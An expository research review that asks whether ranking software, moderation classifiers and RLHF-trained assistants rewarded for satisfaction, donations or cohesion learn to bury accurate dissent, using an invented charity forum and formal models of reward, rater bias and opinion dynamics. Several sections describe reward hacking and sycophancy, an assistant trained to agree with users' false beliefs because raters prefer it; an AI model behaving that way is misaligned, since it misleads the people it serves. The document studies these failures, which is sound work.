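# Do systems rewarded for cohesion, donations or satisfaction learn to sideline accurate dissenters?

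## The question and what would count as evidence

Many online communities, workplaces and chat assistants run on software tuned to raise a community metric, a number that the owners take as a sign that the group is doing well. Examples are the share of members who say they are satisfied, how many return the next month, how civil the conversation is, and how much people donate. Someone who tells the group an unwelcome truth can lower that number. The question is whether software tuned to raise it ends up reducing that person's reach or standing as a side effect.

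In an invented case, a charity runs an online forum for its 1,000 members. Software orders the posts on each member's screen, and the charity's staff reward it based on donations and members' answers to a one-question satisfaction survey. One member, a retired bookkeeper, works through the published accounts and correctly posts that neither the spending nor the bank balance explains $69,000 of the charity's income. Most of the other members like the charity, trust its treasurer and would rather not read her post.

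Real organizations depend heavily on people like her. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) studied 2,402 investigated cases. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The median loss at nonprofit organizations was $69,000. Fear of bad publicity was one reason organizations gave for not going to the police. The sample includes only detected frauds, so it cannot show how many good warnings were ignored or how many tips were wrong.

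### How the software learns

A ranking system chooses which items a person sees and in what order. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, break the process into steps. The system predicts how the person would respond to each candidate post, for example with a click, a complaint or a good survey answer. A formula called the value model combines those predictions into one score for each post, and the person sees the posts with the highest scores. A separate learning process uses data on what people did to improve later predictions.

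Suppose the charity's value model scores each post by adding the predicted chance that a member will report being satisfied to five times the predicted chance that the member will donate. Photographs of the summer picnic have predictions of 0.60 and 0.02, for a score of 0.70. The bookkeeper's warning has predictions of 0.15 and 0.004, for a score of 0.17. Her warning therefore appears below the photographs on nearly every screen, without anyone on the staff having to read it.

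A moderation classifier is trained on posts that people have labelled, for example as abusive or acceptable, and estimates how likely a new post is to break the rules. Above some threshold, the software hides the post or sends it to a human moderator. Nothing in this procedure checks the bookkeeper's sums, and the estimate depends on her wording and how closely it resembles wording that earlier labellers disliked.

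Chat assistants mostly learn from approval by another route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour so that it earns more reward. In a game the reward is obvious, but, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, nobody can write a simple formula for a good answer to a question. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers. From those comparisons they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and it then stands in for them, because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, asking humans at every step would cost too much. The last step adjusts the assistant to maximize, on average,

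r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to question x, π is the assistant in training, and π₀ is the version it started from. KL measures how far the two versions' answers have drifted apart, and β sets how heavily that drift counts against the score. A small β means strong optimization pressure, because the assistant can drift far from π₀ to gain reward. If the charity trains its help assistant on members' choices, and members prefer answers saying the accounts are fine, the reward model will score those answers higher. Agreeing with a person's false view is called sycophancy.

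Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way that does not serve what the score was meant to measure. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that it occurs where the reward model predicts human preference badly, and that it worsens as the system moves away from the reward model's training data. The forum can go wrong in a second way. Its reward model could predict members' approval perfectly and still give a higher score to hiding the shortfall, because what the members approve of differs from what is true.

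*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) models each evaluator's rating as the sum of an action's true value, that evaluator's systematic bias and random noise. Collecting more ratings averages out the noise but not a bias that most evaluators share, so polling ten thousand loyal members would give a more precise estimate that is still biased by their loyalty. The paper proves that when the best-rated action is not the best one, a learner that succeeds at pleasing its raters loses true value at a steady rate for as long as it runs. The proof assumes this mismatch, so experiments are needed to find out how often real groups produce one.

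### Accurate dissent and sidelining

An accurate dissenter, or warner, is a member who states something true that most of the group does not want to hear or does not believe. Suppose that on the day of the bookkeeper's post, another member falsely announces that the treasurer has bought a boat with the donations. Both posts upset people and may reduce giving. A system rewarded only for satisfaction and donations has no input that distinguishes the true post from the false one, and a study that finds critics lose reach has not yet shown that accurate critics do.

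Many dissenters are wrong, or at least cannot show that they are right. The compliance company NAVEX publishes figures on internal workplace reports, and its latest edition covers 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organizations, according to *Whistleblowing* (2026). In NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026), only nine of 24 types of report were substantiated more than half the time. Imminent threats to people, animals or property had the highest rate, at 83%. NAVEX (2025) put the substantiation rate at public companies between 42% and 47%, depending on the region. An unsubstantiated report is not necessarily false, since investigators may lack evidence, but these figures do not support promoting every complaint a community receives.

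Suppose 40 of 100 unwelcome posts are true. A system that hides half of the posts without regard to truth would hide 20 true warnings and 30 false alarms. Whether this helps the group depends on how much harm a missed theft does compared with a false accusation. A system that protected all dissent would keep all 40 true warnings but also all 60 false alarms. The charity needs a way to treat true warnings and false alarms differently, which is harder than tolerating all dissent.

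Sidelining means lowering a person's reach, standing or willingness to speak. The plainest form is removing their post. Ranking the post lower leaves it up where few will find it, and its author may never know. Leerssen (2023) describes "shadow banning" as the allegation that platforms secretly demote users in their recommender systems instead of suspending them. A system can also act on the person by suspending their account or taking away their right to post or to rate others' posts. Community Notes, the crowd-written fact-checking programme on the social network X, ties raters' influence to their agreement with final verdicts. The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union text) counts demotion, removal and account suspension as content moderation.

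The remaining form of sidelining is silence. The bookkeeper remembers what happened to the last member who criticized the treasurer, and she never posts. Logs don't capture this, so a count of removed posts will understate sidelining most in the communities where people have best learned not to dissent.

### Four links

For the answer to be yes, four things must all hold.

1. Unwelcome truths lower the score.
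2. The optimizer, meaning the software or the team tuning it, picks up that effect.
3. It then acts against the message or the person who gave it.
4. The group ends up with less accurate beliefs than it would otherwise have had.

Any of them can fail. For example, a true warning might raise the score if members feel grateful or donors give more to a charity that polices itself.

Whether the optimizer picks up a drop depends a lot on how the owners measure. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports what 18 participants, most of them from large platforms, agreed on at a one-day workshop. Changes to ranking rarely shift people's overall satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect. Questions about single items ("is this post worth your time?") give a more direct signal, and five of the seven platforms present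 used such surveys. But one platform's model for predicting the answers reached a correlation of only about 0.2 with what people said. A charity might trace a dip to one post within the day if it asks members about each post, but probably never would if it surveys them once a year about the forum in general. In formal models, the result depends more specifically on whether agreement and reward covary in the outputs from which training starts.

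An optimizer that does detect the drop could recover the points without burying the post. It could show more picnic photographs to people who have already read the warning, or place the treasurer's reply beside it. If it does bury the post, the group's beliefs may not become less accurate. The bookkeeper can still telephone the auditor, or the members might have dismissed her warning even if it had been ranked higher.

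An experiment that tested the whole chain, from reward to members' beliefs, would run two copies of the forum with the same kind of members and the same written rules. Experimenters would reward the software in one copy for satisfaction and donations, and in the other for something unrelated to approval. They would plant unwelcome posts, some they knew to be true and some they knew to be false, then track how far each one travelled and what members believed about the accounts at the end. They would need the false posts to distinguish the treatment of accurate dissent from that of dissent in general, and the final check on beliefs to test whether lost reach caused harm.

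### Why the choice of metric matters

Systems that reward engagement, meaning clicks, replies, shares and time spent, often favor quarrels. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, together with the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. Users rated the posts picked by the ranking as 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the recent ones, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Experiments in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) point to a mechanism: people with more extreme views engage more actively, so a ranking that rewards engagement makes what they like more visible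 to everyone else. On a forum ranked by predicted replies, the bookkeeper's post might well stay at the top for a week.

That inference needs care, because hostility towards an opposing camp is usually welcome inside one's own, while a warner comes into conflict with her own side. *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of millions of posts on seven platforms, in which users tended to engage more with news that matched the platform's dominant political leaning. Engagement can therefore amplify conflict with outsiders and still favour the local majority.

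To study ranking by satisfaction, Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see each of about twenty posts, then re-ranked the posts by their answers. Anger and partisanship fell. Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping posts by the reader's political opponents, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The exercise was exploratory, the pool of posts was small, and nobody rated the posts for truth, but it illustrates how a feed can become more pleasant by leaving out people who disagree with its reader. Civility scores could have a similar effect, since an accusation of wrongdoing, such as taking $69,000, is hard to make politely.

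The period over which owners measure matters too. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the predictions inside a ranking formula, one- or two-week experiments used to decide whether to launch a change, team goals that run for six to twelve months, and company-wide headline figures. The same change can look bad over one period and good over another. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. The benefit of a warning about missing money takes even longer to appear. The typical fraud in the ACFE study ran for 12 months before anyone detected it, so a two-week test at the charity would record the donations lost because of the warning but miss the money it saved.

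### Learned suppression, written rules and owners' choices

Some systems quiet critics without having learned to do so. The Intercept's *Leaked* (2022) described internal documents about a messaging app that Amazon was planning for its staff. A senior executive, Dave Clark, had said that the main aim was to keep workers from leaving by fostering happiness. The planning meeting was followed by a list of words that would automatically block a message, including "grievance", "ethics", "unfair" and the phrase "This is concerning". The stated purpose was "to prevent a negative associate experience." Amazon replied that it had not approved the programme and had no plans to screen many of the listed words.

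The bookkeeper could hardly have started her post without triggering that filter. But people wrote the rule themselves because they expected concern to lower happiness, and no software discovered that link. The case is therefore good evidence that managers see a tension between a community metric and complaints, but it isn't evidence about what an optimizer learns.

Ovadya and Thorburn's "optimization stack" helps to classify such cases. Designers decide what to predict, how to weigh it and which data to collect. Training makes the predictions more accurate, ranking selects the highest-scoring posts, and the people who write and read posts adjust their behaviour in response. Amazon's word list was a design decision. Prediction and ranking buried the warning on the charity's forum, and the bookkeeper's silence is an adjustment by a user.

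The charity's board complicates this because it chose donations as the reward. It may have done so innocently, or it may have guessed that the choice would hide awkward questions. The software would behave identically in both cases, so we cannot infer the motive from its behaviour. An outsider can still test whether the suppression is learned by changing only the reward, keeping every written rule the same, retraining the system, and checking whether the same true post now reaches more people.

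## Formal models of optimizing for approval and agreement

Mathematical models can show which conditions would lead software to bury true warnings, how strong the effect would be and what would reverse it, but not how often this happens in real forums. The models below differ mainly in whether the software optimizes for high reward, good ratings, little disagreement among members, or plenty of participation.

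### How selection follows reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied why assistants often become more likely to agree with users' false beliefs after training on human feedback. They use the objective from the previous section, reward minus a penalty for drift, but weight the penalty by 1/β, so from here on a large β means strong optimization pressure.

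If training works perfectly, the assistant's chance of giving answer y to question x becomes

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

As before, π₀ is the starting version and r is the reward. Z(x) is the average of exp(βr) over the starting version's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Training in this idealized form multiplies the probability of each answer the starting version might have given by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, so it never creates a new answer.

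Now let g equal 1 for answers with some feature, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 for all others. After training, the feature's frequency is the starting average of g · exp(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the frequency before training gives the paper's central theorem:

change in frequency = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting version's answers. Since Z is always positive, the feature becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when answers with the feature have a higher average exp(βr) than answers without it. If p is the feature's starting frequency, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(βr) with and without the feature, its frequency changes by p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

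The paper is about language models' answers, but its proof can also apply to posts in a feed, because it requires only a starting set of probabilities, a score for each item and a penalty for moving away from the start. Let x be a member of the charity's forum, y a post, π₀ the mix of posts she would see without any tuning, and r the predicted satisfaction and donations. Software that raises the average score while staying close to the original mix ends up with the same formula, so the theorem covers any type of post, including warnings.

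In an invented case, warnings make up 10% of posts and have a reward of 0.2, while all other posts have a reward of 0.6. The share of warnings among the posts that members see is then

0.1 · exp(0.2β) / [0.1 · exp(0.2β) + 0.9 · exp(0.6β)]

This falls to 4.8% at β = 2, 1.5% at β = 5 and 0.2% at β = 10, even though the calculation includes no rule against warnings. The theorem gives the same answer. At β = 2, m₁ is 1.49, m₀ is 3.32 and Z is 3.14, so the change is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.49 − 3.32)/3.14, a drop of 5.2 percentage points.

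The factor p(1 − p) makes the effect easy to miss where warnings are rare. If only one post in a thousand is a warning, setting β to 5 cuts the warners' audience by 86% but lowers the share of warnings by less than 0.1 percentage points, which would be hard to detect in an audit of the whole feed.

When pressure is weak (small β), exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so a feature spreads if its average reward is above that of everything else. Under strong pressure the highest rewards matter most, and Shapira and colleagues point out that a few extremely well-rewarded answers can reverse the result. Suppose one warning in 20 earns a reward of 1.5, because members are grateful and donate more, while the other warnings stay at 0.2. The average warning then scores only 0.265, far below the 0.6 for other answers. The share of warnings falls to 7.5% at β = 2, but climbs to 34% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10.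 At β = 5, the share of ordinary warnings has dropped from 9.5% to 0.9%. A researcher who counted all warnings together would conclude that the software promotes them, even though the ordinary ones had almost vanished.

Many ranking systems simply score a batch of candidates and show the best. The equivalent for assistants is best-of-N, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues show that this changes a feature's frequency by N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting version's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. In the original invented case, a warning wins only if every candidate in the batch is a warning, so the share of warnings falls to 1% with two candidates and 0.1% with three. Only the order of the scores matters, so the share would fall just as far if warnings scored 0.59 instead of 0.2.

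The reward comes from raters' choices between answers, and the paper also works out which choices produce a reward that favours agreement. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the log-odds of raters preferring one answer to another equal the difference between the two rewards. When a user holds a false belief, some answers agree with it and others correct it. If raters' choices fit the model, the mean reward for agreeing answers minus the mean reward for correcting answers equals the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one.

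The gap can be negative even when raters generally prefer agreement. Suppose that for nine out of ten corrections, raters prefer reassurance 60% of the time. The tenth correction includes a bank statement, and raters prefer reassurance to it only 1% of the time. They choose reassurance in 54% of comparisons overall. Yet the average log-odds of choosing reassurance are slightly negative, at −0.09, because the strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs the mild preference against the other nine. Corrections therefore have the higher mean reward.

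These proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, which no deployed system has. However, Shapira and colleagues did find gaps favouring agreement in public reward models, and they propose a correction to the reward.

### When most raters share a bias

Ghasemi and Crowley add something that the covariance theorem lacks, a true value for each action that the learner never sees. Each rating is that value plus the rater's systematic bias and noise, as the previous section described. They state their main result, the steady loss of true value, in terms of regret, the total value that a learner loses by not always choosing the best action. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, which is the usual standard for a good learning algorithm. Suppose the best-rated action is truly worth Δ less than the best one. A learner with sublinear regret on the ratings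 must end up choosing the best-rated action in nearly every round, and each such choice costs Δ. For standard algorithms, the true regret after T rounds is at least

T · Δ − O(√(T ln T))

The second term grows more slowly than T, so the true regret is linear in T. Ghasemi and Crowley call this objective decoupling.

An invented case with five raters shows why averaging does not help. The forum's software must either show or hide the bookkeeper's warning. One rater reports the true value of each option. The other four are loyal to the treasurer, so they rate showing the warning 6 points below its true value and hiding it 3 points above. The ratings contain no noise.

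| Action | True value and honest rating | Rating from each loyal member | Mean of all five | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the warning | 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Hide the warning | 3 | 6 | 5.4 | 6 |

Hiding scores higher on both the mean and the median. Over 1,000 such decisions, a learner that quickly learns which choice is rated higher loses nearly 5,000 points of true value, while choosing by coin toss would lose about 2,500.

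The loyal members' ratings shift the comparison by 9 points. Taking the mean reduces that shift to four-fifths, or 7.2 points, which still exceeds the true 5-point advantage of showing the warning, so the group makes the wrong decision. If the shift were only 6 points, the mean would reduce it to 4.8, and the group would narrowly make the right decision. Using the median would still lead to the wrong one, because the median ignores extreme ratings. That protects a group against a few wild ratings, but here it excludes the honest one.

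A cleverer method is the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a standard tool for combining labels from a crowd, which estimates each person's reliability by how well they agree with the others. The four loyal members agree with one another, so the algorithm would rate them as reliable and discount the honest rater. Ghasemi and Crowley tested it in a simulation where a learner repeatedly chose among ten options. The algorithm did very well when 20% of the raters were biased but broke down once biased raters were the majority. With 80% biased, the learner lost true value at the same rate as with simple averaging. The paper therefore proposes checking raters against a few independently known facts instead of against one another.

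Two further simulations had the same 80% majority. In one, software moved around a grid where most raters gave 10 points to a square of "candy" whose true value was slightly negative. Learners using the mean rating and the median rating both chose the candy. In the other, most raters penalized a simulated hopping robot for moving, and with a standard learner, it learned to stand still.

The researchers chose the 80% figure rather than measuring it in real groups. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared bias should be worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, since someone who holds a misconception will tend to mark down its correction. A members' forum has that structure by design, because members rate the warnings that contradict their own beliefs.

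### Reducing disagreement by changing who hears whom

Owners who want a calm community may reward agreement itself. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) models this with a network administrator, representing the software or team that decides whose posts each person sees.

Their account of how opinions form is the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Each person i has an innate opinion sᵢ between −1 and 1, which never changes, and an expressed opinion zᵢ, which does. The tie weight wᵢⱼ measures how much persons i and j hear from each other. At each step, everyone moves to a weighted average of their own innate opinion and what their contacts express:

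zᵢ ← (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)

Repeating this leads to stable opinions z = (I + L)⁻¹ s, where I is the identity matrix and L is the network's Laplacian. The Laplacian is a matrix with each person's total tie weight on the diagonal and the negative of each individual tie weight elsewhere. Because people's innate opinions keep influencing them, they can disagree indefinitely.

The paper measures two kinds of division:

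- Disagreement is the sum of wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)² over all pairs.
- Polarization is the sum over all people of their squared distance from the average opinion.

Disagreement includes only differences between people who hear each other, so an administrator can reduce it by bringing opinions together or by separating people who differ. In each round of the model, opinions settle, and the administrator then picks the tie weights that minimize disagreement given those opinions. The overall change in the weights (the square root of the sum of squared changes) can be at most a fraction ε of the same measure for the original weights. Each person's total tie weight must also stay the same, so that nobody spends less time on the platform.

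This tends to increase polarization because, once opinions have settled, three quantities add up to a constant: polarization, twice the disagreement, and the sum of the squared gaps between people's innate and expressed opinions. If disagreement falls, at least one of the other two must rise. People who hear less from opponents drift back towards their innate opinions, which shrinks those gaps, so polarization must rise.

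Chitra and Musco ran the model on networks of 556 people who had posted in Reddit's politics forum and 548 Twitter users debating the 2013 Delhi election. With ε at 0.5, polarization rose about 700-fold in the Reddit network and 60-fold in the Twitter network. The Reddit increase is less dramatic than it looks because that network started very close to consensus. Polarization on this measure cannot exceed the number of people, so a 700-fold rise among 556 people must have started below about 0.8.

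The paper also shows why such a consensus can be fragile. In a random network of two equal camps with opposite innate opinions, polarization is roughly 2n/(2nq + 1)², where n is the size of each camp and nq is the average number of ties a person has to the other camp. The formula does not depend on ties within a camp. In a community of 1,000, cutting the average number of cross-camp ties per person from five to two would raise polarization from about 8 to 40.

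In the Reddit network, disagreement also rose whenever ε was below 0.7, so the administrator failed at its own goal. An invented case with three people shows how that can happen. Let 0 mean that the charity's accounts are fine and 1 that money is missing. Two members have innate opinions of 0 and the bookkeeper has an innate opinion of 1. Each of the two has a tie of weight w to her. The tie between the two has no effect, because they always agree. Solving the equations gives

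majority's view = w / (1 + 3w)

bookkeeper's view = (1 + w) / (1 + 3w)

disagreement = 2w / (1 + 3w)²

| Tie weight w | Majority's view | Bookkeeper's view | Disagreement | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.118 | 0.394 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.628 |

Cutting the tie's weight, w, from 1 to 0.01 reduces disagreement from 0.125 to 0.019, and the majority almost stops believing that money is missing. But disagreement first rises to 0.167. A weaker tie makes each difference of opinion count for less, but it also lets opinions drift apart, and at first the drift has the larger effect. Disagreement falls below its starting level only when w is under 1/9.

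The administrator's choice therefore depends on when it measures disagreement. If opinions are held fixed, disagreement is proportional to w, so an administrator that judges each change by current opinions, as in Chitra and Musco's model, always finds that cutting the bookkeeper off reduces disagreement. If it instead made small changes from w = 1 and waited for opinions to settle before measuring, it would find that weakening her tie to the other members increases disagreement and strengthening it reduces disagreement, so it would strengthen the tie.

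The three-person case drops the constraint that each person's total tie weight stays fixed. With three people, that constraint would prevent any change to the network, because the three totals determine all three ties. In a larger network, it would keep a lone dissenter connected to the majority, since any weight she loses with one member must go to another, and all the others hold the majority view. An administrator could isolate dissenters only if there were several to connect to one another. The published model therefore describes isolated factions better than one ignored bookkeeper. A feed that can show her post less often is closer to the three-person version.

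*Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis, 2017) gives a three-person example with the same innate opinions, but holds the network's total weight fixed by allowing only one tie, of weight 1. Joining the two people who agree produces disagreement of 0 and polarization of 0.667. Joining the dissenter to one of them produces disagreement of 0.111 but cuts polarization to 0.222. An administrator rewarded only for low disagreement would join the two who agree, leaving the dissenter with no ties.

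Chitra and Musco found that a small change to the administrator's objective prevents most of the damage. They added a penalty equal to γ times the sum of the squared tie weights. Squaring penalizes concentration because one unit of weight on a single tie adds 1 to the sum, while the same unit spread evenly over ten ties adds only 0.1. The administrator then makes many small adjustments instead of a few large ones. With γ = 0.2, polarization rose by at most 4% at any value of ε, and disagreement by at most 5%. The penalty requires no judgement about who is right, so it would preserve the reach of false alarms and true warnings equally well.

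None of these numbers measures what a real feed did to its users. Chitra and Musco estimated people's innate opinions by scoring the sentiment of their posts and running the opinion model backwards, a method they call rough. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wider evidence on filter bubbles, feeds that narrow the range of views a person sees, is mixed across platforms and measures.

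### Silence without removal

A dissenter may also stop posting because of the reactions she expects. In *Spiral of Silence*, Bao and Liu (2025) model a platform that removes only abusive posts, from either side. Each member belongs to a majority or minority camp and decides whether to post by weighing personal motivation, how many readers the post will reach, and the likely balance of likes and dislikes. When the platform removes abusive posts, the remaining posts face less competition and reach more readers. For a civil member of the minority, most of those extra readers are opponents.

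Whether this puts her off depends on how much weight, from 0 to 1, readers give to a post's camp rather than its tone. In a community split 70 to 30, where a dislike hurts as much as a like pleases, Bao and Liu's formulas imply that stricter moderation encourages civil members of both camps to post if the weight on camp is below 0.36, and discourages both if it is above 0.83. Between those values, civil members of the majority post more and those of the minority post less. As the minority shrinks towards a single person, the lower threshold falls to 0.25 and the upper one disappears.

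Bao and Liu also consider a platform that shows posts mainly to the author's own camp. Minority members then face less hostility but have fewer readers, and on balance this encourages the civil ones only when readers care a lot about which camp an author belongs to. It would do little for the bookkeeper, who needs to reach people who disagree with her.

*Rational Silence and False Polarization* (Sarkar and Hadfield, 2024) models a group in which moderates on both sides fall silent. Each member chooses how forcefully to speak. Speaking is more rewarding for people with stronger opinions and less rewarding when their opponents are forceful. Forceful speech also carries a penalty, which stricter moderation increases. People with mild opinions gain too little from speaking, so they stay silent. On the charity's forum, a member who admires the treasurer but has noticed one odd payment would go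 quiet before a member who wants the treasurer gone.

In simulations with 100 members, stricter moderation of everyone reduced participation and led members to believe that the other side was more extreme than it was. Sarkar and Hadfield also model a recommender that is rewarded when a member speaks. For each member, it chooses between sources that portray both camps as moderate and sources that exaggerate how extreme they are. Moderates were better represented in the communities around the first kind of source. Even with this reward, some members stayed silent, and they tended to hold moderate opinions while believing that others held extreme ones.

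### What the models assume about raters and truth

| Model | People whose reactions matter | Role of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Raters whose choices may favour agreement; unlimited data | Researchers mark which users' beliefs are false, but the reward need not reflect this |
| Ghasemi and Crowley | Raters with lasting biases that more data cannot remove | Every action has a true value, hidden from the learner |
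| Chitra and Musco | No raters; the administrator sees opinions and takes agreement to be what people want | None |
| Bao and Liu | Readers who dislike abuse and dislike the other camp | None |
| Sarkar and Hadfield | Members with fixed opinions who speak when it benefits them | None |

If a model doesn't represent whether beliefs are true, its results apply equally to someone giving an accurate warning and someone spreading a false rumour. In the three-person case, if the bookkeeper has made an arithmetic mistake and no money is missing, cutting her off brings the majority closer to the truth.

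Under the covariance theorem, optimization affects accurate and inaccurate dissent differently only if their rewards differ. In the forum example, 10% of posts are warnings and other posts have a reward of 0.6. Suppose that 40% of the warnings are true. If true and false warnings have the same reward, optimization makes both rarer and leaves the proportion of true ones at 40%. Now suppose that true warnings are less welcome, perhaps because they are harder to dismiss, and have a reward of 0.2 against 0.4 for false ones. At β = 5, only 20% of the warnings that members see are true. If the rewards are reversed, because members respect good evidence, 64% are true. Warnings become much rarer in all three cases, but in the last one those that remain are more likely to be true than before. Which case is closest to reality depends on how people react to true and false warnings, which has to be observed.

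## What people and moderation tools flag

Training will disfavor the bookkeeper's post only if people or software rate it badly. Laboratory experiments on bad news are a clean test of whether people do this, because the experimenters choose the news and can make sure the messenger didn't cause it.

### Disliking the person who brings bad news

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on how people react to someone who brings bad news. In one, participants learned the result of a random drawing from a messenger who had no influence over it, and they liked the messenger less when the news was bad. In the other experiments, participants disliked the messenger more when the bad news was unexpected, and this dislike went along with a mistaken belief that the messenger meant harm. The dislike weakened when participants learned that the messenger had good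 intentions.

Both findings are relevant to the charity's forum, where most members trust the treasurer. The bookkeeper's news is therefore unexpected, and some will suspect her of a grudge. She might lose less goodwill by first explaining that she has supported the charity for years and wants it to survive. In the earlier hypothetical case, strong optimization (β = 5) cut warnings from 10% of what members saw to 1.5%. If a friendlier opening raised the reward for warnings from 0.2 to 0.3, their share would be 2.4%, which is over 60% higher but still only about a quarter of the original share.

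The experiments varied how good the news was and what the messenger intended, but not whether the news was true. They therefore don't show whether people punish true bad news more than false bad news, and that difference determines whether optimization makes the remaining warnings more or less reliable. Participants also rated the messenger rather than the message. Their dislike might not show up in a forum that scores only posts, but it would in one that gives each member a reputation score.

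### Accounts of racism on a neighbourhood platform

*Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023), a Stanford doctoral thesis, provides field evidence from millions of posts on a social media platform that connects people who live near one another. It compares posts in which people described suffering racial discrimination with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. Since both kinds are negative, a difference between them is unlikely to reflect only a general dislike of complaints.

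Five widely used moderation algorithms from major online platforms disproportionately flagged the accounts of racism for removal as toxic, and so did human users. The five included large language models that were recent in 2024 but are now several generations old. Replacing an older classifier with one of these language models did not by itself solve the problem.

In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who only witnessed this kind of suppression came to think worse of the community and of their place in it. Lee also found that onlookers felt more alienated from the platform hosting the discussion. Removing an unwelcome post can therefore lower satisfaction too, so a system rewarded for satisfaction may learn to leave the post up.

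That reason may not be strong enough to protect a minority. Suppose that removing a post raises the satisfaction of 900 members by 0.1 points each and lowers that of the other 100 by 0.5 points each. Total satisfaction rises by 40 points, so a system rewarded for average satisfaction would still remove the post. It would keep the post only if the 100 lost more than 0.9 points each. Ranking the post lower instead might avoid most of their loss, because few members would notice.

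Replies can also affect what onlookers believe. Sanchez, Harrington and colleagues (2024) studied people who watched others discuss someone's experience of racism, in *Observers of social media discussions about racial discrimination condemn denial but also adopt it*. As the title indicates, onlookers disapproved of replies denying that it was racism, yet adopted the denial themselves. Readers may therefore not believe a person's account of racism even if it stays online.

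When the researchers reframed the wording of the platform's guideline, people across the political spectrum became less likely to flag accounts of racism. Some of the flagging therefore reflected how people understood the rule, not just a fixed hostility to the subject. This result concerns human behaviour and doesn't show whether a classifier trained on the new flags would also become more lenient.

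These findings do not establish whether the accounts were accurate. What a neighbour shouted across a fence is rarely recorded, and a moderator who sees only the post cannot check it. The findings show that people and software penalize a kind of unwelcome testimony, but not that they penalize true testimony more than false. But if most of the accounts are honest, a penalty that ignores truth mostly harms honest people.

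### How a comment gets its toxicity label

A user's flag is only a request. *Who Gets Flagged?* explains that platforms rely partly on users to report offensive posts, and that platforms then decide whether to remove them. Flags affect a learned policy only if someone trains software on them or on the resulting decisions.

Developers of toxicity classifiers usually collect labels more directly, by showing each comment to several people and asking whether it is toxic. They combine the answers into one label, such as the majority's verdict or the share who said yes, and train the classifier to predict that label from the text.

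Perspective, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The likelihood of leaving resembles a retention metric, but it concerns one discussion instead of a whole site, and raters guess whether people would leave instead of counting those who do. A politely worded warning should not meet the definition, but raters could judge a claim "unreasonable" because they don't believe it. Perspective will run only until December 31, 2026, and its operators will not offer direct help with moving to a replacement, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

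Suppose ten loyal members of the charity rate the bookkeeper's post, and six call it unreasonable and off-putting, giving it a label of 0.6. Ten strangers with no opinion of the treasurer might produce a label of 0.1 for the same words. A classifier trained on the members' labels would learn to give high scores to posts like hers, and with a threshold of 0.5 it would hide them, even if nobody had designed it to protect the treasurer.

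What raters know about a writer can change their labels. In an experiment described by the University of Washington's Allen School (2019), crowd workers called 55% of a set of tweets offensive when they saw only the text, and 44% when they were told the writer's dialect and race. Only 33% of the tweets offended the workers personally, so many of the labels seem to have been guesses about how other people would react. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict what raters think will offend others.

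Combining annotators' answers into one label also hides disagreement. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a study of tweets containing words from a hate-speech list. A majority of annotators recognized only 5% of the tweets as hate speech, and all annotators agreed on only 1.3%. Conventional classifiers still score 0.95 on ROC AUC, a standard accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers accounted for the disagreement among annotators, the score was at most 0.73. The higher score is calculated as if the combined label were correct and everyone who disagreed with it were mistaken.

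Asking raters whether a post is true would not solve this. In another study that Stanford HAI describes, people read statements about supposedly real events, and only 70% agreed on whether most of the events had happened. On the forum, raters who wrongly trust the accounts would label the warning false.

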